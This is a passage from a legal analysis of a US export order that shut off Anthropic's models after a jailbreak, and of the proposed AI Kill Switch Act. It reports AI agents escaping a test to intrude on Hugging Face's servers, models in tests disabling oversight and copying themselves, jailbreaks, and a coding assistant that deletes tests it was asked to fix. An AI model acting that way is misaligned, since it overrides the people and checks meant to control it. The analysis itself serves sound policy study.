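An *ultra vires* claim is a claim that an agency has exceeded its powers. The company must show that the agency plainly went beyond the powers Congress gave it and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The D.C. Circuit has compared the claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last-second throw in American football.

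The leading export case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on its list of restricted foreign buyers for using forced labour. The company argued that the provision creating the list refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism, but not to human rights. The court upheld the listing under a catch-all clause that lets the department take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute and not prohibited by law. It also said judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign policy and national security.

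The ruling weakens several of the arguments against the June order. The best ones, on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is a deemed export, rely on the department's own regulations and advisory opinions, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Critics of the order also argue that the House would not have voted for the Remote Access Security Act if the power it would grant already existed. The textile company made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the judges gave it no weight.

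Anthropic could have a stronger case under § 4817, one of Lutnick's two grounds for the order. In that section, Congress required a process for identifying sensitive technologies, which the department seems to have skipped, and exempted informational materials. But the government could drop § 4817 and defend the letter on the military-intelligence regulation alone.

Two newer doctrines might help a company. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, notes how heavily the export bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Court based *Loper Bright* on the part of the APA from which the export statute is exempt. War on the Rocks raises the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great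 economic or political importance. Calling a chatbot's reply an export might be such a decision, but no court has yet applied the doctrine to AI. Without one of these doctrines, an *ultra vires* claim against the June order would probably fail in Washington, even if the government has misread the word "export".

### Retaliation

Constitutional claims avoid most of these difficulties. The leading case on retaliation is *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), about a teacher who lost his job after telling a radio station about a school memo. The plaintiff must show that the Constitution protected its speech and that the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

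Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon case. She wrote that the government's actions reflected a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also wrote that empty claims of national security are "not a blank check" to punish critics (Dent, 2026, *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'*).

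The same claim would be harder to prove against the June order, because the government could point to Amazon's report and the suspected Chinese access as reasons it would have acted anyway. Anthropic would also have to separate its speech from its conduct, because criticising the Pentagon is protected speech but keeping a model online after officials ask for its removal probably is not. If officials acted because the company was slow and dismissive on the phone, their decision may have been petty or sensible, but it was not clearly retaliation for speech.

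The government would also cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security purpose. That case concerned the entry of foreigners, where presidents have unusually wide power, so a judge would not have to apply it to an American company, but a judge inclined to defer to the government could.

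### Pretext

Sometimes an agency gives a respectable reason to hide its real one. In 2018 the same department, under Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, announced that the census would ask about citizenship, saying this would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court called the official reason "contrived" and sent the decision back to the department.

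June was somewhat similar, in that Lutnick's letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence while officials talked publicly about the jailbreak. But both worries could be sincere, and an agency may have more than one reason for a decision. The Court also said that judges should look behind an official explanation only after a strong showing of bad faith.

The bigger obstacle is that the census plaintiffs sued under the APA, and § 4821 rules out APA suits over export orders. A company therefore cannot challenge an export order just because the stated reason was false. It can use the false reason as evidence of retaliation, but if the real reason was something else, such as helping a competitor, it would need another constitutional claim.

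Anthropic has also made it harder to call the security concern a pretext. A few days before the order, Amodei published an essay saying that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, including in cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) argues that this makes even an excessive security concern look reasonable. A judge might see it that way, although Amodei also asked for third-party assessment and safeguards against political favouritism.

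### Pressure without an order

A company can sue over a threat even if no order follows. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban books, but a distributor stopped selling the titles. The publishers sued and won.

Under *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the modern test is whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The National Rifle Association alleged that a New York insurance regulator had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if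 it stopped doing business with gun groups. That is similar to the imagined call in which an official contacts a company about a jailbreak and brings up its chatbot's answers on trade policy. With a recording of the call, the company would have a good case.

Usually there would be no recording, and the company would be reluctant to sue. Its users would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs said that officials had pressured social media companies into deleting their posts. They lost because they could not trace the harm to particular acts of pressure. The *Vullo* rule also covers only threats against speech. An official who threatens export controls to make a company join a voluntary testing programme or sign an accord may be abusing her power without violating it.

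The threat of damages does little to deter officials either. In 2025 an appeals court held that the regulator in *Vullo* was immune from paying them, and the Supreme Court has made it almost impossible to win damages from individual federal officials for violating the First Amendment.

### Selective enforcement

Anthropic's most obvious complaint about the government's action in June is that it restricted only Anthropic's models. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows how hard it is to turn such a complaint into a legal claim. Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles suspected that prosecutors were choosing cases by race. They showed that in all 24 comparable cases their public defender's office had closed in one year, the defendant was black. The Supreme Court held that this did not entitle them even to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified people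 of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

A company would therefore need comparable cases before a judge would order the government to hand over any documents. Anthropic seems to have some, since other models could apparently reproduce what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable 5. The government would reply that the right comparison is between whole models, and that in June no rival matched Mythos. The claim would depend on which comparison the judge accepted, and no statute specifies which one to use.

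Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government does not publish "is informed" letters. A company that receives one can't be sure that its competitors have not received one too. The defendants in *Armstrong* did not have this problem, because criminal charges are public. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat.

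Even if a company can point to a similar company that the government treated better, it must show an improper reason for the difference, such as its political views. Without that evidence, it has to prove that the difference had no rational basis, which is hard because officials can nearly always suggest one.

### Due process and secret evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process of law. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. In 2012, on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to know what the government planned to do, see the unclassified evidence and respond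 to it. The statute governing these reviews barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that Ralls could still challenge the fairness of the procedure.

Under the same rule, Anthropic could have demanded Amazon's report and any unclassified assessment by the government's AI testers. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no details. But the government has two good answers. In an emergency, it may act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. It could also deny that an export ban takes any property, because the Supreme Court held more than a century ago, in a dispute over imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could respond that the order also ended its service to American customers.

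Customers have a weaker claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a nursing home wanted a hearing before the government ended the home's public funding. The Court held that they had no right to one because the decision affected them only indirectly. By that reasoning, a hospital that loses Fable 5 because of an order to Anthropic has no right to be heard before the government issues the order.

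*Ralls* does not cover classified evidence. The National Security Agency's view of Amazon's findings is likely to be classified, and a judge could read it in private without showing it to Anthropic. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case. If officials relied mainly on classified material, the company would have to challenge their decision without seeing most of the reasons for it.

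Winning on due process might also do a company little good. The court in *Ralls* ordered the government to show the company the evidence and consider its reply, but did not return its wind farms. The judgment came almost 22 months after the president's order, and the case ended in a settlement.

### Whether a model's answers are free speech

EFF, a digital-rights group, compares limits on access to AI models with the limits on exporting encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. Some courts at the time accepted that computer code can be protected speech. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because their developers publish the weights. A company that sells hosted access does not publish its code, so it has to argue that the model's answers are speech.

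Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Anthropic could argue that it shapes Claude's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. The opposing argument is that nobody at the company chooses or sees a particular answer. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. Users have a simpler argument, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for communist mail from abroad.

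That argument helps only some users. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights, so the institute could not have made a free-speech claim itself.

Even if a model's answers are speech, the government may restrict them for a good enough reason. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed without deciding that the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership burdened free speech. It upheld the law because keeping Americans' data from China was an important interest unrelated to what people said on the app. TikTok objected that Congress also disliked what China might make the app show, but the Court answered that Congress would have passed the law to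 protect the data even without that motive.

Much of that decision would help the government. Protecting networks from hackers is also an important interest unrelated to anyone's opinions, and working attack code is closer to a tool than to an argument. But the Court was deferring to a law that Congress had passed openly and that gave TikTok 270 days, while Lutnick gave Anthropic no time. The *TikTok* test also bars restrictions that burden substantially more speech than necessary, and Lutnick's order stopped Fable 5 from answering even harmless questions.

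Courts almost never uphold restrictions based on viewpoint, so if a president openly withdrew a model for being "too woke" in its political answers, the company should win. A careful official would instead give a security reason, such as a jailbreak.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Part of its development team is Canadian and works from Canada. The company filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Lutnick was among the defendants.

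Legion argued that the order exceeded the export statute and violated the emergency powers act and the APA. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction to block enforcement in the meantime, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. § 4821 would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. Lutnick had not used the emergency powers act, so that claim was relevant to his order mainly through § 4817.

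Anthropic was not a party, so Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's complaint that Anthropic had "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences". This argument is strong for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered, and a little weaker for Legion's American staff, whom it did not.

Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lawyers have reason to use such words because judges in Washington usually treat lost money as irreparable harm only if the loss threatens the survival of the business. A small software company could plausibly make that claim, but it would have been harder for Anthropic, which was taking in more than $100 million a day.

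Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion had voluntarily dropped the case by July 7 (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), and no judge had ruled on any of its arguments. Legion might have been able to continue. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his lawsuit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would not put him back. Lutnick had not ruled out restricting the models again. But a small company that has its tools back has little reason to pay for a test case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

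### How a challenge would have run in June

If Anthropic had sued in Washington on the first working day after the order, it would have asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. A judge can issue a restraining order within days, and it normally lasts up to 14 days, while a preliminary injunction lasts until the case ends. To get either, Anthropic would have had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favoured it.

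The timing in the calendar below is based on real cases. Judge Lin granted an injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued the Pentagon. In *Changji Esquel*, the appeal took 257 days from the injunction ruling.

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, June 12 | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m. |
| 3 | Monday, June 15 | Anthropic sues and files both emergency requests |
| 5 | Wednesday, June 17 | The judge hears the request for a temporary restraining order |
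| 10 | Monday, June 22 | The government's written answer on the injunction is due |
| 18 | Tuesday, June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls, as he did in reality |
| 20 | Thursday, July 2 | The judge rules on the injunction, at the pace of the Pentagon case |
| 277 | March 16, 2027 | The appeals court rules, at the pace of *Changji Esquel* |

On this schedule, the ruling on the injunction would have come two days after the controls ended, so only the temporary restraining order could have shortened the shutdown. But a judge ruling on that order five days after the letter would have had almost no evidence except the two sides' statements, while the government warned of hostile hackers. Most judges would hesitate to put the models back online on that basis. If one had, the government could have asked the appeals court to suspend the ruling within a day or so, and users who regained Fable 5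 on Wednesday might have lost it again on Thursday.

Anthropic could also have sued in San Francisco, where Judge Lin sits and the D.C. Circuit's rulings do not bind the judges. That might have improved its chances of winning, but it probably would not have sped up the case.

Courts can move faster when they want to. In June 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Three levels of courts decided the case in 15 days, and the newspaper won. But the government had to go to court and prove its case to stop publication. With an export order, the model goes offline first, and the company has to persuade a judge to allow it back online.

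### Why a company may choose not to sue

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that both sides had signalled they wanted a quick settlement. A company in that position has to consider what a lawsuit would do to the talks. Once in court, officials who might have quietly lifted an order may feel they have to defend it, and their lawyers may tell them to stop talking.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that talks alone would bring the model back after 18 days. A lawsuit has a 25% chance of bringing it back on day 5, but if it fails, the talks take 30 days because relations have soured. The expected time offline if the company sues is then

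0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 30 = 23.75 days

or almost six days longer than if it only negotiates. At the $39 million a day assumed earlier, suing would cost about $224 million more on average. With these odds, the lawsuit is worthwhile only if losing it would delay the settlement by less than about four days. A company that expected the talks to fail would reach the opposite answer, which may be why Anthropic sued the Pentagon. By the time it sued, Hegseth had already carried out his threat, and the designation had no end date.

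A company would have other reasons not to sue. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in two courts, and it would need officials' goodwill for its next release. A lawsuit could have forced it to disclose records about jailbreaks and about the foreign organisations it had given access to Mythos. Even if it had won completely on the meaning of "export", the government could have tried another statute. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was thanking the administration for "their ongoing partnership" while Legion was calling the order existential.

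That was probably sensible for Anthropic, but it left the law as uncertain as before. The next company to receive a letter will have no ruling to rely on, so it will have the same reasons to settle.

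## How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on July 23, 2026, would give the government a shutdown power specifically for AI. Officials would no longer have to justify a shutdown by arguing that a chatbot's reply is an export. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks against attack.

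The text that Lieu's office posted is stamped July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced. Press accounts of the introduced bill give the same thresholds, triggers and fines.

### Which companies the bill covers

A system counts as "covered technology" if its developer used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others over the internet, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

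Officials can check these figures fairly easily. But the revenue must come from "such technology", which could mean one model or a company's whole line of models. If it means one model, the bill would not cover any new model at first. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have covered Anthropic's operation of it until January 2027, and then only if the model had earned $500 million in 2026. The drafters probably did not intend this, since the newest models are usually the ones that worry officials.

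The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. A hypothetical case from Colgan and colleagues supports this objection. In it, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work. That company would probably fall below the revenue threshold. The bill would probably cover the model's developer, but the developer has no control over the adapted version.

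The Secretary could also change who is covered. The bill requires the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, the national-security importance of what companies are building, how developers make their weights available and anything else the Secretary thinks relevant. The bill doesn't limit how far the thresholds may move. An update could close the gap for new models, but a hostile Secretary could also lower the revenue threshold until it caught a particular company. Rulemaking is a clumsy way to attack one company, though, because the department would normally have to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court.

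### What a company must be able to do

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a covered company has to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means the model's processing of requests
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how the last of these differs from the first. The Secretary must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, but companies have to build them only if the Secretary decides to require them. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, says that the act would "establish a graduated response framework". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* likewise presents the milder measures as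 requirements.

The bill requires a company to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service, which is a much lower threshold than a catastrophe. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but the bill does not stop an official from sending a company a list of names and asking it to suspend their accounts voluntarily. If the list included a campaign group that had criticised the administration, the company would be in much the same position as the book distributors in *Bantam Books*.

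A company must report a covered incident to the department within 15 days of learning about it. That deadline is slow for a bill whose supporters stress speed, since the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems in July lost access within three days.

The bill does not require companies to prove that their switches work before an emergency. The binding rule on shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards, so companies may have to build their switches before they see the guidance. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. Read literally, that would excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as it met the repair deadline. Adam Thierer predicted that companies would meet only the minimum standard, and these provisions make that more plausible,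 although the Secretary could add regular tests when updating the rule.

### The four triggers

The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds.

| Trigger | What officials can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | Whether somebody gave the instruction and whether the system stopped | Whether a fault or delay amounts to interference |
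| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | The deaths and, roughly, the losses | Whether the system caused them, and whether its conduct was unintended |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Whether the monitor missed something | Whether the system hid it, and what its "intention" was |
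| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | Whether it changed its safety restrictions or gained access to its own weights | What its goal was, and what the developer or operator had intended |

Only the second trigger sets a minimum level of harm. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. A coding assistant that is asked to fix a program failing its tests, and deletes the tests instead, arguably meets that definition. The bill gives more serious examples, such as a system that defies instructions in critical infrastructure or subverts its monitoring, but it introduces them with the word "including", so other events can qualify. A judge might read the definition more narrowly in light of those examples. Until one does, officials could probably find a qualifying event at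 any company whose models handle millions of tasks a day.

An official who can always point to a trigger has leverage over a company even without issuing an order, and could misuse it. The main restraint is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Deleted tests could not justify withdrawing a model worldwide, but they might justify an order to slow it down, which officials could use as a starting point for bargaining.

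The harm trigger is the easiest to verify but probably the least useful in an emergency. Investigators may need weeks to estimate economic damage, and ten people may already have died by the time the trigger is met. The other triggers allow earlier action, but the findings they require are easier to dispute.

Even under those triggers, the emergency power applies only after an incident has happened, however credible the risk was beforehand. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill as a way to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the list of milder capabilities the Secretary must consider.

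Two of the triggers also depend on what the developer or operator intended, which gives companies some protection against political orders. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers on trade policy would struggle to call them loss of control if the company intended those answers. But those triggers would also not apply to a company that deliberately built a system to do something dangerous.

### Who makes the finding and who checks it

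An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The Secretary, acting through CISA's director, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The bill requires consultation, not agreement.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
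4. CISA verifies this through an audit, operating data or an inspection.
5. The Secretary reports to Congress on the finding, the measures and the company involved.

The audit in the fourth step checks whether the company obeyed the order but does not review the officials' finding. All three officials who take part in that finding serve under the president. The bill sets no standard of proof for the finding and does not require an outside expert to examine it. The report to Congress has no deadline, so the Secretary could explain the decision months later.

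The duty to notify users is a real safeguard. In June, Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic privately, and the public learned of it because Anthropic spoke out and reporters obtained copies. Under the bill, the company would have to tell customers that the government had ordered the shutdown and how it affected them, though they would not necessarily learn why.

Under a separate clause, public-records laws would not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. It does not mention the government's own finding, which officials could still try to withhold under other exemptions. The clause will disappoint Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* reports that he stopped short of supporting the bill.

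The bill also does not require officials to treat comparable companies alike. It says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so officials could act after one company's incident and ignore a similar one at a competitor they favour. ControlAI wants officials to be able to stop several companies at once, but this would be difficult under the bill because an order goes to the company "at issue". If researchers found the same flaw in three companies' models but only one model had caused an incident, the other two could stay online.

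### Getting an order lifted

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The order stays in force in the meantime, so a company that uses the full 48 hours could be offline for seven days before it gets a decision. That would mean $273 million in lost sales for the invented model that earns $39 million a day.

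The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. A company also has only 48 hours to formally request reconsideration. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to finish the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. Under the bill, a company that took that long to repair its model could still write to the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to reconsider the order.

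The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill provides considerably stronger judicial review than export law does. It does not exempt orders from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges could presumably cancel an order that the evidence did not support. A company generally cannot challenge an order on that ground under the export statute.

The court might still take months. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear Anthropic's challenge to one of the Pentagon's designations quickly, but it ruled 170 days after refusing to suspend the designation. The majority deferred heavily to the Pentagon. A company could ask the judges to suspend a shutdown order in the meantime, but the bill sets no deadline for them to decide.

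The bill gives a right of review only to the company that receives the order, so a customer like Legion LegalTech would need another legal basis to sue.

### What defying an order would cost

A company that violates the emergency provisions faces a fine of up to $20 million a day. Other violations carry up to $2 million a day. The weight of the larger fine depends on the company's size:

| Annual revenue | Average daily revenue | $20 million as a share of daily revenue |
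|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the bill's threshold) | $1.37 million | About 1,460%, or roughly 15 times |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $47 billion (Anthropic's run rate in May) | $129 million | About 16% |

A company near the threshold could not afford to disobey for long, but a very large one could. The model in the invented example would earn $39 million a day if it stayed online, so its owner could pay the maximum fine and still keep $19 million a day before operating costs. In purely financial terms, disobeying would be profitable for any model that brings in more than about $7.3 billion a year.

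The fine would also be delayed, because the Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to be heard. A large company would have more reason to fear the clause that lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can then sue. If a judge ordered the company to comply and it refused, it would risk being held in contempt of court. The bill contains no criminal penalties of its own, whereas Lutnick's June letter threatened criminal prosecution.

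Officials who wanted to misuse the fine for political ends would have more leverage over the smallest covered companies than over the largest, whose models more people depend on. Officials can also adjust the amount. They have to consider the company's culpability and good faith, but also "any other factor that justice may require", so a company on good terms with the department might expect a lighter fine for the same offence.

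### The July intrusion under the bill

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. In their announcement, they claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind the intrusion, but its text may not cover the incident.

OpenAI is large enough to meet the bill's size requirement, but the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and earns money from. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI was not selling the unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 had earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single model, OpenAI fails the test for both models. If it means OpenAI's whole line of models, the company might qualify, but officials would still have to explain why an unreleased model belonged to a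 line that OpenAI sold.

The testing exclusion is another obstacle, because an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a test. Officials could answer that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers, and that an environment from which agents had escaped was no longer controlled. The second reading makes more sense of the bill, because the usual reason to exempt tests is to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely, and this test was not safe for Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the first reading is also plausible. Broadband Breakfast lists the question as open, and the CyberScoop article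 assumes that the exclusion applies.

If officials overcame both obstacles, they could probably find a trigger. The attack killed no one, and no public estimate put the damage near $100 million, so they would have to cite concealment or loss of control. Before carrying out the attack, some agents had written that it was arguably unauthorized, which would help show that OpenAI had not intended it.

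OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, a day after it started shutting down the tests. Under the bill, it would have had until August 4 to report, and by then an order would have had little left to stop. The department could have used its subpoena power sooner, but only if it had already suspected OpenAI.

Congress could fix much of this with two amendments. One would cover systems that developers use only internally, and the other would end the testing exclusion when a system reaches someone else's computers.

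### The June jailbreak under the bill

In their announcement, the sponsors also claim that the bill addresses the June dispute. They complain that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" and promise a remedy for models with "insufficient guardrails", but none of the bill's four triggers mentions inadequate safeguards.

In June, people got Fable 5 to give help that it should have refused. As far as the public record shows, the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused measurable damage. Under the act, officials would have had to rely on loss of control, whose examples include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a high-stakes context. They could have argued that Anthropic had trained Fable 5 not to help find security flaws, and that it helped find them anyway when Amazon's researchers asked it to repair code.

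Anthropic would argue, more convincingly, that the model pursued only the goal its user gave it. If the officials' reading prevailed, every successful jailbreak would count as loss of control. Researchers find jailbreaks all the time, so the power would have almost no limit. Anthropic could add that Amazon's work was red-teaming, although the researchers were using a product on public sale, which may not be a controlled environment. On the narrow reading of the revenue test, the Act would not cover a three-day-old model anyway. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos would not fit any of the triggers either.

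The bill probably would not have authorised the June order, but it leaves export controls untouched, so Lutnick could still have sent the same letter the same evening. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would create a framework, but officials who found it inconvenient could go on using the older powers, so it offers little reassurance to a company that fears a pretext.

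### Supporters and critics

The groups that endorsed the bill include ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. Mark Beall, the AI Policy Network's president, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects companies that can reliably stop their agents to win customers and enter riskier markets sooner. This is a good argument for building an off switch, but it does not show that the law should require one, since by his account companies would profit from building it anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI offers part of the case for a requirement. He points out that no law guarantees that a developer can shut down its own system, and he wants Congress to settle the matter before there is a crisis.

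Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. These tests help justify the requirement to maintain a switch, but they could not trigger an emergency order because the bill excludes structured testing.

The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is evidence of support for making companies build that capability, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters would trust the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use it.

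The Reason article compares the bill with American drone regulation, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held back commercial drones while China took a more permissive approach and came to dominate the market. Thierer told the magazine that drones can deliver blood to distant villages in Africa, but that this is illegal in America. The comparison is weak because the AI Kill Switch Act, unlike a licensing system, does not require approval before a release. Companies would have to maintain a switch and report incidents, and the strongest companies can already stop the models they host.

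Thierer has a better point about speech. He calls a mandated kill switch over an information or communications system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Lieu could reply that the bill's triggers concern a system's conduct, not its opinions, so they are harder to use against a chatbot's political answers than the "unacceptable risk" test in export law. But the bill defines loss of control so loosely that an official could cite a minor technical incident to justify an order that was really about speech. The company would then need evidence of the true motive, which is as hard to get under this bill as under any other law.

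The CyberScoop article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw in the chip that others could exploit. The article acknowledges that the chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. The comparison also overlooks a difference that favors the sponsors, which is that the House bill leaves the switch with the company instead of giving outsiders a way in. The article's warning about foreign customers is stronger. A foreign government that already worries about American control of its technology will not be reassured by a law that requires every major American provider to be able to cut it off when Washington orders it.

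Critics also doubt that a switch would work in the worst case. The Washington Examiner article opens with an AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Ordering the company to shut down the system would then accomplish nothing. The bill addresses this only by requiring the company to maintain a working switch beforehand, so the lack of compulsory testing is one of its more serious weaknesses.

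Klaassen and Frazier complained that lawmakers had not made clear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act deals well with who would give the order, naming one official and two others to consult. It is reasonably clear about what an order would shut off if the model is hosted and on sale, but unclear if a company uses the model internally. The Act is weakest on when an order would be justified, because three of its four triggers have no minimum level of harm.

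### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the same day Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits and report incidents, and it includes its own emergency power. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains how that power would work.

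| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| What officials must find | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk exists |
| Models used only internally | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable only on a fresh finding |
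| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the Secretary, at an expedited hearing |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
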